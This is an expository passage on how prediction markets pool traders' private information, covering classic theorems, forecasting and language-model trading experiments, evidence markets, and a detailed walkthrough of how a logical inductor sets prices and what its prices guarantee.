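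Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, turned this into a general theorem. If risk-averse traders have already made every exchange that would benefit them all, given what they knew at the time, and then receive private information, they can never agree on a further trade. The theorem assumes that both sides' willingness to trade is *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows the other is willing, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. If both sides expected to gain whenever a trade went ahead, a plan to trade in those circumstances would have benefited them both from the start, so it would have been among the exchanges they had already made.

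Milgrom and Stokey also found that the information revealed by price changes "swamps" each trader's private information. This led them to ask how information gets into the price if informed traders either ignore what they privately know or don't trade. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theory avoids this question by assuming that everyone can already calculate the equilibrium price.

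In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described a related problem. Gathering information usually costs money. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could recover that cost by trading, so nobody would gather any, and prices would have no information to reflect. They concluded that prices must stay imperfect enough for traders to recover the cost of research.

The sponsor of a market maker solves part of this problem by paying for information. When the price is 50 cents and b is $5, a trader who knows the answer for certain can earn almost $3.47. But if finding the answer costs $4, nobody will look for it. Once someone has moved the price close to the right answer, other traders can earn almost nothing by knowing it. The choice of b therefore determines which facts are worth discovering, as well as how much money it takes to move the price.

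### When prices reach the pooled answer

In the example of independent evidence, three trades were enough to combine everything the traders knew. Ostrovsky's *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (2012) examines when trading combines all the traders' information in general, even if they plan ahead and try to mislead one another. In his model, risk-neutral traders share a prior probability distribution over a finite number of possible states of the world, and each has partial information about which state is true. They take turns trading, with no limit on the number of turns.

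Whether the price comes to reflect all the traders' information depends on the security they trade. A security is *non-separable* if, under some prior, every trader expects the same payoff whatever they privately see, even though the actual payoff can differ from it. Otherwise it is *separable*. Ostrovsky proved that in every equilibrium, the price of a separable security converges to the payoff that someone with all the traders' information would expect. For a non-separable security, there is some prior and some equilibrium in which the price doesn't converge to that value.

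The reason is roughly that a price can settle only if nobody can gain by moving it. If a separable security settled at the wrong price, some trader would have a chance of seeing information that made another trade profitable.

A market price can fail to reflect what traders know together. Suppose Ada has computed one binary digit of pi and Ben has computed another, and a share pays $1 if the two digits are equal. Each thinks the other's digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so whichever digit they found themselves, they see a 50 percent chance of a match. If the price opens at 50 cents, neither of them trades. If it opens at 30 cents, Ada raises it to 50, but Ben learns nothing from this because she would have done so with either digit. The price then stays at 50 cents forever, even though Ada and Ben could determine the answer by combining their digits.

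A share that pays $1 only if both digits are 1 is separable. Ada moves its price to 50 cents if her digit is 1 and close to zero if it is 0, so Ben can work out her digit and then whether the share pays. Ostrovsky shows that every security that pays out in exactly one state is separable, as is every security whose value is a sum of the traders' signals.

The first market would also work if Ada and Ben shared a slightly different prior. If they both thought Ben's digit was 51 percent likely to be a 1, Ada would move the price to 51 cents if she had a 1 and to 49 if she had a 0, so Ben could infer her digit from the price. Separability can be fragile too. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* that a small change in the traders' private information can remove it. In their model, traders can buy extra information in every period.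 As the cost of that information falls, almost every security comes to pool information, and the change is sudden.

Ostrovsky's traders also have precise probabilities. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that prices of separable securities can fail to pool information when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike that kind of uncertainty. The market maker's opening price, which contains no information, can then affect how much information the market pools. The paper reports both effects in experiments and identifies a narrower class of securities whose prices still pool the information of such traders.

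### Asking traders what they believe

If prices captured everything traders knew, asking traders for their beliefs would add nothing. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Are markets more accurate than polls*, using a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a market on 113 yes-or-no questions about world events, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal by a certain date. The volunteers traded with each other, without an automated market maker. Before confirming an order, they had to state their probability for the event.

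People generally traded in line with the probabilities they stated. Only 16 percent of orders would have lost money on average if the trader's stated probability were right. Dana and colleagues then compared the market price with a combination of the stated beliefs, using a form of the Brier score that runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
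|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple mean of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Mean of the most recent 20 percent | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight on accurate forecasters | 0.217 |
| The same, moved towards 0 or 1 | 0.210 |
| Average of the last row and the market price | 0.210 |

The improvement from 0.227 to 0.210 is small, and for stated beliefs alone it was not statistically significant. But the average of beliefs and prices was significantly better than prices alone, and it beat them on 85 percent of the questions. So the traders knew something that the price did not reflect, even though they could see the price and were free to trade on what they knew. The stated beliefs did best when the question was months from being settled and when there was a wide gap between offers to buy and offers to sell. Prices did better just before a question was settled.

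The comparison somewhat favored stated beliefs, because the method of combining them had been tuned on data from an earlier year. The method's last step squares the odds of the average belief to make up for what averaging loses when people have separate evidence, as in the exponential market. Applying the same step to market prices didn't improve them, which one would expect if traders had already learned from each other to some extent. The volunteers also had little money at stake. They received a $250 gift card for taking part and otherwise competed for a place on a leaderboard.

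### AI traders

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested more directly whether traders can work out what others know from prices. Three language models traded in turn with a logarithmic market maker. Each received one or two private signals about three yes-or-no facts, and the models' combined signals always determined the answer. All the securities were separable, so perfectly rational traders would have brought each price to the security's true value.

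The hardest version is based on an old logic puzzle. Each of three traders has a fact that only the other two can see, and a "yes" share pays out if exactly two of the three facts are true. In the experiment, all three were true, so the share was worthless. The first trader sees two true facts, thinks there is an even chance that her own is false, and sets the price at 50 cents. If she had seen two false facts, she would have known that the share was worthless, so everyone can now rule that out. The second trader also sees two true facts and leaves the price at 50 cents. If the third trader's fact had been false, the second trader would have known that his own was true and would have moved the price to zero or a dollar. Because he didn't, the third trader can conclude that all three facts are true and move the price to zero.

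Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026, using eight models in twelve teams. In April he ran another 576 with three newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The table shows how often the final price was within 10 cents of the truth.

| When the share pays out | What was true | Four strongest January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two facts are true | All three | 66.0% | 80.6% |
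| All three facts are true | Only two | 86.8% | 100% |
| All three facts are true | All three | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Exactly two facts are true, and traders see each other's facts | All three | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the hardest version, the newer models reached the truth no more often than the older ones, but their markets ended within 10 cents of the wrong answer less often. That share fell from 30 percent across all the January teams to 10 percent in April, while the share that ended near 50 cents rose from 38 percent to 66 percent. The traders together knew the answer even in these markets, although a price of 50 cents usually suggests that nobody knows it. The first two trades should leave the price at 50 cents, so if a market ends there, nobody acted on the last step of the argument.

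Letting the models post public comments did not improve the results, although three honest comments would have settled any of the questions. Longer trading and instructions to plan ahead made no detectable difference either. When Galanis asked the models about the logic puzzle separately, they described it fairly accurately, but none of them seemed to recognise it in the market.

People have similar limits. In the experiments that Galanis reviews, most people manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others think. He also cites an analysis of 664 laboratory markets with human traders, in which prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of the traders' private information. Ostrovsky's theorem assumes that traders can carry out every step of reasoning, so separability does not guarantee that the price will come to reflect all the information held by a particular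 group of people or programs.

### Paying for reasons as well as bets

Much of this difficulty arises because traders have to infer each other's evidence from a single number. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) argue that a prediction market shows what a crowd believes but not why. They propose paying traders to submit their evidence too.

Their market uses Hanson's rule, but b falls as good evidence accumulates. Each trader receives the new b times the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, minus the old b times the logarithm of the probability the previous trader gave it. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so lowering b increases the payment. If the price is 50 cents and a trader submits evidence that lowers b from $5 to $4 without changing the probability, the trader earns log 2 dollars, or 69 cents, whatever the outcome. At a price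 of 95 cents, which the trader thinks is right, the same evidence would earn an average of 20 cents. Traders therefore earn the most for evidence when the market is least certain. The sponsor's maximum loss is the same as before.

Paying for evidence would help in the earlier examples. If Ada published her evidence, Ben could check whether it already included his, which determines whether the right price is 83 cents or 68 cents. In the market on two digits of pi, Ada could earn money by publishing her digit, and Ben would then know the answer.

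In the share-trading version, a fall in b moves the price even if nobody trades, because the price depends on the number of shares sold divided by b. If the price is 70 cents, evidence that lowers b from $5 to $4 raises the price to 74 cents, even when that evidence counts against the event. The price is then misleading until someone trades on the evidence.

Hossain and colleagues also propose using this market for questions that no outside event will settle, such as which of two language models is better at a task. The submitted evidence would decide the outcome, so traders could influence the result they were betting on. To limit this influence, the market picks the winner partly at random, with better odds for the alternative that has more support. The more evidence any one trader holds, the more random the choice has to be.

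The scheme depends on a reliable measure of evidence quality, because traders could otherwise be paid for material that is false, irrelevant or copied. Hossain and colleagues propose using a language model as the judge and letting traders stake money to challenge its decisions, but they concede that the judge remains a single point of failure. Mathematical evidence is easier to check, because a program can recompute a digit of pi or verify a formal proof without judging how convincing it is.

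## How a logical inductor sets its prices

A logical inductor's only outside evidence is the proved sentences it receives from a *deductive process*, which releases them day by day and never retracts one. In the standard example from Garrabrant and colleagues, on day n the process releases every theorem of ordinary arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The inductor must also price sentences whose proofs are much longer and sentences that have no proof.

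The algorithm receives sentences only as labels. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its input as a series of facts like "#92305 or #19666 is true", with no indication of what either number stands for.

### The criterion

On any given day, a *plausible world* assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that agrees with everything proved so far and treats "not", "and" and "or" correctly. It doesn't have to meet any other condition, so a world in which the 87,653rd digit of pi is both a 7 and an 8 stays plausible until the deductive process releases something that contradicts it.

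A trader's net worth depends on the world. It is the cash the trader has received minus the cash it has paid, plus $1 for every share it owns in a sentence that is true in that world, minus $1 for every such share it owes. Write V(n, W) for the trader's net worth after day n in world W. The trader *exploits* the prices if the set

{ V(n, W) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is plausible on day n }

has a lower limit but no upper limit. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits. A trader is *efficiently computable* if the time it needs on day n never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents this criterion as one answer to the problem of pricing unproved statements.

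Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks a limited amount of money before the proof arrives. After that, each new share adds 50 cents to the trader's net worth in every plausible world, so the trader exploits the market.

A trader can also exploit the prices of sentences that are never proved or refuted. In another of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, a trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. The deductive process then proves "A or B". In every world that is still plausible, the shares are worth at least $10, even if neither A nor B is ever settled. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

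### Strategies without jumps

Each day, a trader submits a *trading strategy*, which specifies how many shares of each sentence it will buy or sell at every possible combination of prices. The algorithm needs the whole strategy because the prices and the trades depend on each other.

This circularity can leave a market with no workable price. Suppose a sentence says that its own price today is below 50 cents, and a trader buys one share if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise, so it trades at every price. At 49 cents, the sentence is true and the trader buys a share for less than it is worth. At 50 cents, the sentence is false and the trader sells a share for more than it is worth.

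Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow only continuous strategies, in which a tiny change in price makes only a tiny change in the order. A trader that buys a share at 49 cents and sells one at 51 must trade nothing at some price in between. In effect, traders can read prices only to a finite precision. Their strategies are formulas that combine present and past prices and fractions using addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and division in which the divisor is never less than 1. A Kelly bettor's demand grows without limit as the price approaches zero, so it would have to be capped. Manski's risk-neutral traders would have to switch gradually from buying to selling as the price rises.

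One trader described by Garrabrant and colleagues compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, which means the same thing. It buys the cheaper of the two and sells the more expensive, in an amount equal to the difference in price. If the prices are 40 and 45 cents, it trades a twentieth of a share of each and makes a quarter of a cent in every world. Unlike the experts whose predictions many forecasting programs combine, this trader makes no predictions of its own and only corrects one inconsistency in the market's combined forecast.

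### Turning every trader into one

The algorithm starts from a list of all efficiently computable traders. No procedure can tell in general whether a program will always finish in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial and uses the polynomial as a time limit. Each day, if the program produces a valid strategy within the limit, the trader uses it, and otherwise the trader makes no trades. The list includes every efficient trader, along with many that trade badly or not at all.

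A part of the algorithm called *Budgeter* limits the damage that a foolish trader can do. Suppose a trader has budget b. In world W, let H(W) be its net worth from past trades and L(W) the amount that today's trade would lose. Budgeter multiplies the whole trade by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

1 / max(1, L(W) / (b + H(W)))

The quantity b + H(W) is the money the trader has left in world W, so the trade shrinks just enough to keep the trader from overspending in any plausible world.

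For example, a trader buys 4 shares of A at 30 cents on Monday, and its strategy for Tuesday is to buy 5 more at 40 cents. The table shows what Budgeter lets it do if A remains unsettled.

| Budget | Monday's purchase | Tuesday's purchase | After Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 3.33 shares | none | Stopped |
| $2 | 4 shares | 2 shares | Stopped |
| $3 | 4 shares | 4.5 shares | Stopped |
| $4 | 4 shares | 5 shares | Still trading |

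Budgeter permanently stops a trader once the trader's own strategy would have lost its whole budget in at least one plausible world. The version with a $2 budget can't trade again, even if a proof of A arrives on Wednesday and shows that it was right about A. A possible loss is enough to ruin a trader here, whereas in the earlier markets only an actual loss could. To compensate, the algorithm runs a separate version of each trader for every whole-dollar budget.

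Proofs change how much a trader can spend. If the deductive process proves A before Tuesday, no plausible world remains in which buying A loses money, so the version of the trader with a $2 budget can buy all 5 shares. A proof of "A or B" can also let the trader buy more. Suppose Tuesday's plan is to buy 5 shares of B at 40 cents instead. Before the proof, Budgeter allows only 2 shares, because A and B might both be false. After the proof, buying B can lose money only in worlds where A is true. The trader has $4.80 in those worlds, which covers the $2 purchase, so Budgeter allows all 5 shares.

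Proofs affect prices only through Budgeter, apart from anything that traders work out for themselves. A trader that keeps selling a proved sentence below $1 loses money in every plausible world until its budget is gone. Buying the sentence can't lose money, so Budgeter never restrains those purchases.

*TradingFirm*, the next part of the algorithm, adds up the trades of all these budgeted traders. The kth trader on the list joins on day k, and TradingFirm multiplies the trades of its version with budget b by 2^(−k−b). The first trader's $1 version has a weight of 1/4 and its $2 version a weight of 1/8, while the tenth trader's $1 version has a weight of 1/2048. There are infinitely many budgets, but those beyond a certain size don't restrict that day's trades, so the computation is finite. The firm can lose at most $2, which is the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over every trader and budget.

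If any trader on the list exploits the prices, the firm does too. A version of that trader with a large enough budget b makes exactly the same trades. The firm's net worth is at least 2^(−k−b) times that version's net worth, minus the $2 that all the others could lose. Because that version's gains are unlimited, the firm's are too. The algorithm can therefore satisfy the criterion by stopping just one trader, the firm, from exploiting the market.

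### Choosing prices that the firm can't beat

The last part, *MarketMaker*, sets each day's prices after receiving the firm's complete strategy for that day. On day n, it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars from that day's trades in any world. These gains add up to less than $1 over all days, so the firm doesn't exploit the prices, and neither does any trader on the list.

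*Brouwer's fixed-point theorem* shows that such prices exist. Suppose we raise the price of each sentence by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lower it by the number the firm would sell, keeping it between zero and $1. Because the firm's strategy is continuous, this adjustment is a continuous function from one list of prices to another, so the theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade a given sentence, buys it at $1 or sells it at zero, so it can't profit.

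The exact prices might not be fractions that a computer can write down, so MarketMaker tries one list of fractions after another until it finds one at which the firm's possible gain is small enough. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend this search for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can run but that has influenced practical methods.

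Unlike Hanson's automated market maker, MarketMaker receives the firm's strategy before it sets prices. As a result, it loses less than $1 in total across all sentences and all days.

The protection is weaker against traders far down the list. The firm gains less than $1 and its other traders lose at most $2, so the kth trader's version with budget b can gain up to 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. With a $1 budget, the limit is $12 for the first trader and about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars for the hundredth. A different ordering of the list would give other traders the low limits and could change the price on any given day.

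MarketMaker also gives a price of zero to every sentence that the firm doesn't trade. On an early day, a famous conjecture may have a price of zero only because no program on the list has traded it yet.

### An earlier method for defeating a gambler

*Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, used the same idea in 2005 for one event at a time. In each round of its game, a gambler called Skeptic announces a continuous function S(p), the number of shares it will buy at each possible price p. A player called Forecaster then chooses the price, and Reality determines whether the event happens. If S(p) is zero at some price, Forecaster chooses that price. If Skeptic would buy at every price, Forecaster chooses 1, and if Skeptic would sell at every price, Forecaster chooses 0. Skeptic's money can never grow, even if Reality picks the outcomes to help Skeptic.

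*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the result to many quantities at once, which is closer to pricing many sentences. *Predictions as statements and decisions* connects the result to a lemma by Levin, which makes it possible to produce ideal forecasts for any test of randomness. Skeptic's strategy must be continuous if Forecaster names a single probability. If the strategy can jump, Forecaster has to choose the forecast partly at random. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk 2007) derives the randomized version from the continuous one by smoothing out Skeptic's jumps.

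How sensible these forecasts are depends on what the gambler, Skeptic, tests. Suppose Skeptic tests only whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall. Forecaster can then choose 1 whenever the forecasts so far add up to less than the number of events that have happened, and 0 whenever they add up to more. The total error never exceeds 1, and Vovk and colleagues remark that Forecaster "fulfils his task too well". But even for a series of coin tosses, every forecast is 0 or 1, as if the outcome were certain.

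To get more useful forecasts, they gave Skeptic many strategies, each betting only when the forecast is close to a particular value. They tested the resulting forecasts on 1,000 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The forecasts were almost identical to those of Laplace's rule, which follows the frequency observed so far. When 1,000 zeros came next, the forecasts fell fairly quickly. When 1,000 ones followed, they rose again but slowed around 0.5.

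We may therefore learn very little from a price that no trader can beat if the class of traders is small. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by including every efficient program among the traders. The calibration of their prices depends on traders like the ones in this experiment.

### Why the price isn't an average of beliefs

Some traders in a logical inductor do behave as if they had opinions. Suppose one program demands 0.8 − p shares of a sentence at price p, and another demands 3 × (0.2 − p). They buy below 80 and 20 cents respectively and sell above those prices, so we might say that they believe the sentence to degree 0.8 and 0.2. Their demands cancel when

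(0.8 − p) + 3(0.2 − p) = 0

which gives p = 0.35. The simple mean of the two beliefs is 0.50. The price is lower because the program with the lower belief trades three times as hard.

If every trader demands sᵢ(pᵢ − p) shares, the price is the average of the numbers pᵢ, weighted by sᵢ. Ada, Ben and Cyd would set a price of 58 cents if sᵢ were the same for all three. If sᵢ were proportional to each trader's budget, the price would be 51 cents, as in the Kelly market. If sᵢ were ten times as large for Cyd as for either of the others, the price would be 22 cents, even if Cyd had no more money and no better record than before.

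In a Kelly market, a trader's share of the money measures how well it has predicted. A logical inductor doesn't automatically give successful traders more influence. TradingFirm's weights never change, and Budgeter can shrink a trade but not enlarge it, so a successful trader gains influence only if its own program makes larger trades as it wins. Some programs on the list do this, but other successful ones keep trading the same small amounts.

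MarketMaker's tolerance can also move the price away from any average. Suppose the two programs with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2 make up the firm's whole strategy. On day 1, MarketMaker can accept any price between about 20 and 57 cents, because the firm can't gain more than 50 cents at any price in that range. By day 10, the price has to be within about a tenth of a cent of 35 cents.

Sometimes the traders' demands leave the price undetermined even without this tolerance. If one trader buys a share at any price below about 70 cents and another sells a share at any price above about 30 cents, their trades cancel at every price in between. The price then depends on the order in which MarketMaker searches the fractions.

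The idea of an average breaks down more completely when traders connect several sentences. Let p be the price of a sentence and q the price of its negation. One program demands 0.8 − p shares of the sentence, and another demands 0.5 − q shares of the negation. If they were the only traders, the prices would be 80 and 50 cents, which add up to $1.30. An *arbitrageur*, a trader that profits from inconsistent prices, now demands k(1 − p − q) shares of both, like the bookmaker in a Dutch book. Trades in each sentence must cancel, so

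(0.8 − p) + k(1 − p − q) = 0

(0.5 − q) + k(1 − p − q) = 0

| Strength of the arbitrageur (k) | Price of the sentence | Price of its negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 1.300 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 1.100 |
| 10 | 0.657 | 0.357 | 1.014 |

The arbitrageur moves both prices even though its strategy implies no probability for the sentence that could be included in an average. Changing k changes the prices even if the other two programs stay the same. As k grows, the price of the sentence approaches 0.65, the mean of the 0.8 and 0.5 that the other two programs' strategies imply for it. So the price can approach an average in a special case, but only because the arbitrageur forces the other two programs to trade against each other.

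According to *Market Logic I*, an earlier draft of the algorithm used special arbitrage rules to keep related prices consistent. The published version instead lets traders bet on logical combinations of sentences and relies on their trades to keep prices consistent.

### Wealth that depends on the world

In a logical inductor, a trader can have different amounts of money in different plausible worlds, so its money doesn't give it a single weight as it does in the Kelly market. Suppose programs X and Y start with $5 each, and X buys 8 shares of A from Y at 40 cents. While A is still unsettled, they trade on an unrelated sentence B. X trades as if B has probability 0.9, and Y as if it has probability 0.1.

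| How to measure their money | X | Y | Wealth-weighted average for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In worlds where A is true | $9.80 | $0.20 | 0.88 |
| In worlds where A is false | $1.80 | $8.20 | 0.24 |
| With A valued at its price of 40 cents | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.50 |
| In the worst plausible world for each | $1.80 | $0.20 | 0.82 |

A proof or refutation of A would show which of the first two rows was right. But some sentences have neither, so the deductive process might never decide between them. Valuing A at its market price gives a single answer, as in Beuoy's version of the Kelly market, but it explains one price by another when the meaning of both is in question. Budgeter uses the worst plausible world, but only to limit how much each trader can lose. It doesn't use that amount as a weight in setting the price.

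Averaging the prices of two logical inductors does not always produce a logical inductor. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* shows this with a counterexample, answering a question from Sam Eisenstat. It uses sentences that are each true exactly when their price in the first inductor's market is below 50 cents on a given day. The first inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents. The second inductor is more powerful and cannot be exploited even by traders with enough time to calculate the first one's prices, so it learns to price the true sentences near $1 and the false ones near $0.

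The average of the two markets' prices is about 75 cents for a true sentence and 25 cents for a false one. A simple trader can exploit the averaged market by buying whenever the price is near 75 cents, selling whenever it is near 25, waiting for the sentence to be settled, and repeating. It makes about 25 cents each time. The averaged prices therefore fail the criterion, even though each inductor's own prices satisfy it.

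### Finding a market behind any logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is one way to meet the criterion, but another program might produce unexploitable prices without simulating any traders. In *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* (2019), John Wentworth argued that even then, exactly the same prices arise in a market made up of every polynomial-time trader and one extra trader that balances all their trades.

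The proof begins with a single trader, T, which has a budget of $1. The balancing trader always does the opposite of T. When T buys three shares, the balancing trader sells three, so the market clears at the given prices. This would work at any prices if the balancing trader had unlimited money. The remaining step is to show that a finite budget is enough when a logical inductor sets the prices.

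If T's possible losses never reach $1, Budgeter doesn't change T's trades, and T's possible gains have an upper limit because T doesn't exploit the prices. If T's possible losses do reach $1, Budgeter stops T after a finite number of trades, which can produce only a finite gain. In both cases, T's gains never exceed some amount G. The balancing trader loses what T gains, so it never loses more than G.

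Wentworth extends this to all polynomial-time traders by adding up their trades and having the balancing trader take the opposite side of the total. He says this works as long as the traders' combined budget is finite. But a finite budget limits only their combined losses. Each trader's gains also have a limit, but infinitely many such limits can add up to infinity. For example, if the kth trader could gain 4^k dollars and had a weight of 2^(−k), its weighted gain could reach 2^k dollars, so the total over all traders would have no limit.

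A different choice of weights closes the gap. Let the kth trader join on day k with a budget of $1, and let Gₖ be a whole number of dollars that its gains never exceed. Give it the weight

2^(−k) / (1 + Gₖ)

The kth trader then contributes less than 2^(−k) dollars to the combined gain, so all the traders together gain less than $1, and a balancing trader with $1 can take the other side of every trade forever. Limiting each trader to a budget of $1 excludes no strategy, because a trader that needs to risk more has a scaled-down copy elsewhere on the list. But these weights depend on the whole future of the market and may not be computable.

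Conversely, if the prices are exploitable, the balancing trader must eventually go broke, whatever positive weights the other traders have. In the market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, the balancing trader would have to keep selling a proved sentence at half its value. So a sequence of prices is a logical inductor exactly when, for some choice of these weights, a trader with finite money could bet against all the efficient traders at those prices forever.

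This helps explain the criterion, but not why a logical inductor has one price rather than another. The balancing trader in Wentworth's proof does the opposite of the others at every price, so if the market clears at 35 cents, it also clears that day at 60 cents. A commenter on his post points out that the opposite of a polynomial-time trader is also a polynomial-time trader. If each trader and its opposite had equal weight, their trades would cancel at any price without a balancing trader.

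A change to the balancing trader can make the logical inductor's price the only one that clears the market. Suppose that price for a sentence today is r, and the balancing trader demands an extra r − p shares at price p. Total demand is then zero only when p equals r. The extra demand is also zero at that price, so the balancing trader makes the same trades there as before. But r has to be built into the balancing trader in advance, and this is why the market reproduces the logical inductor's price.

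The balancing trader also doesn't have to be efficient or well informed. It could hold the price of a true and easily proved sentence at 3 cents for a million days, lose a finite amount of money, and then start pricing the sentence sensibly. The criterion allows this, so the fact that a market sets the prices is no evidence that they reflect anyone's reasonable opinion on a particular day.

Wentworth sees the result as a reason to model many agents as markets of smaller agents instead of giving each a single utility function. The theorem shows that any logical inductor can be described this way, even one whose programmer never simulated a trader, so the traders in the description needn't correspond to anything inside the reasoner.

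## What a logical inductor's prices guarantee

The logical induction criterion concerns only profits, not truth or evidence, so showing that the prices behave like probabilities takes a further argument. Economists have a similar problem with stock prices. Shafer (2006), in *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency*, separates two claims that the efficient-markets hypothesis combines. The first is that nobody using public information will multiply their money by a large factor without risking bankruptcy. The second is that prices are expected values under some probability distribution that changes only in response to relevant information. Some economists took the failure of money-making strategies as support for the whole hypothesis, while others took any price change without news as a refutation. Shafer argues that the first claim can be true when the second is false.

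By definition, a logical inductor satisfies a version of the first claim that limits computing time instead of information. Garrabrant and colleagues derive much of the second claim from this version. Their basic method is to suppose that the prices lack some desirable property, then describe an efficient trader that would exploit them.

### Prices in the limit

Suppose the price of a sentence fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 40 and sell it when the price next rose above 60. The trader would make at least 20 cents per cycle and never own more than one share, so it would exploit the market. The price of every sentence must therefore approach a limit.

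The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. The price of a proved sentence must approach $1, because a trader could exploit any lower limit, as in the market that kept pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. If A and B can't both be true, the limiting price of "A or B" must be the sum of their limiting prices, because otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one. A theorem that Haim Gaifman published in 1964 shows that these conditions are enough for the limiting prices to define a probability distribution over all the worlds consistent with the axioms. The limiting price of a share is its expected payoff under that distribution.

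A program can easily price provable sentences correctly in the limit. It could price every sentence at $0 and raise a sentence's price to $1 when it finds a proof. Its prices would be useless to anyone who wanted an estimate before the proof.

### Patterns that prices reflect before there are proofs

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and its running time on the nth input grows enormously with n. Each sentence of the form "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" can still be proved by running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth such sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are, and that the same holds for any list of provable sentences a computer can generate efficiently. They compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved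 formulas after checking enough of them.

The theorem is stated for the nth sentence on day n, but it extends to more than one sentence a day. The even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences each form an efficient list, so the theorem applies to each list separately and the market eventually covers two sentences a day. A similar argument works for any polynomial number of sentences a day.

Prices also come to reflect relationships between sentences whose truth is still unknown. In the same example, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" come to add up to about $1, even if no efficient trader can predict which is true. If exactly three of every seven sentences in some series are true, the seven prices come to add up to about $3.

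### Why the price of a distant digit approaches 10 cents

The right price for "the nth digit of pi is a 7" depends on how hard the digits are to compute. Theorems about provable patterns don't settle it, because the statement is true for some n and false for others. A program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so efficient traders can compute it by day n. For large enough n, a logical inductor's price on day n will be close to $1 if the digit is a 7 and close to $0 if it isn't.

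To get a price of 10 cents, Garrabrant and colleagues use digits much further out. Their nth sentence is about the digit in position A(n, n), where A is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61. The fourth is a number with far more digits than the observable universe has atoms.

They assume that a tenth of these digits are 7s, and that no efficient rule can select infinitely many of them among which the long-run frequency of 7s is different, even if the rule reads the market's prices. They call such a sequence *pseudorandom*. Suppose that the price of the nth sentence on day n nevertheless keeps returning to 8 cents or less. A trader can exploit this by following the rule

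shares bought on day n = (1 − unsettled shares already held) × f(price)

where f is 1 at 8 cents or less, 0 at 9 cents or more, and falls in a straight line in between, so that the strategy is continuous. The first factor ensures that the trader never holds more than one unsettled share in total. The trader may not have time to run the whole deductive process, so each day it spends a limited number of steps checking which sentences the process has settled. It counts a sentence as unsettled until a check succeeds.

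The total number of shares the trader buys grows without limit. If it didn't, there would be a day after which the trader bought less than half a share in total. The deductive process would eventually settle every sentence the trader had bought before that day, so the first factor would rise above one half. The next time the price was 8 cents or less, the trader would buy more than half a share, which is a contradiction.

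The trader's purchases also make a profit. They are an efficient selection from the sequence, so by assumption about a tenth of the shares pay out. Once the number of shares bought, S, is large enough, the payouts average at least 9.5 cents a share, and no share cost more than 9 cents. At most one share is unsettled, which can reduce the trader's net worth by at most $1. In every plausible world, its net worth is therefore at least

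0.005 × S − 1 dollars

which grows without limit. Since no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, the price can't keep returning to 8 cents. The argument works for any level below 10 cents, and a similar trader that sells shares rules out any level above it. The price therefore approaches 10 cents.

The same proof applies to lists of provable sentences. Every sentence in any selection from such a list is true, so the prices must approach $1.

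### Calibration

Whether a price can be taken at face value is a separate question from whether a pattern leads to the right price. Take an efficiently generated list of sentences that are all provable or refutable, and consider the days when that day's sentence is priced between 79 and 81 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if there are infinitely many such days, and the fraction of their sentences that are true converges, the limit is between 79 and 81 percent.

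The fraction of true sentences might never converge. In one of the paper's examples, sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in a block is true if a certain distant digit of pi is even, and false if it is odd. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents, as long as no efficient trader can predict the digits. But a true block brings the fraction so far to at least 90 percent, and if the next block is false, the fraction drops below 10 percent. Anyone who checked the record would usually conclude that the prices were badly calibrated. For sequences like this, the theorem guarantees only that the fraction keeps returning to the priced range, or arbitrarily close to it.

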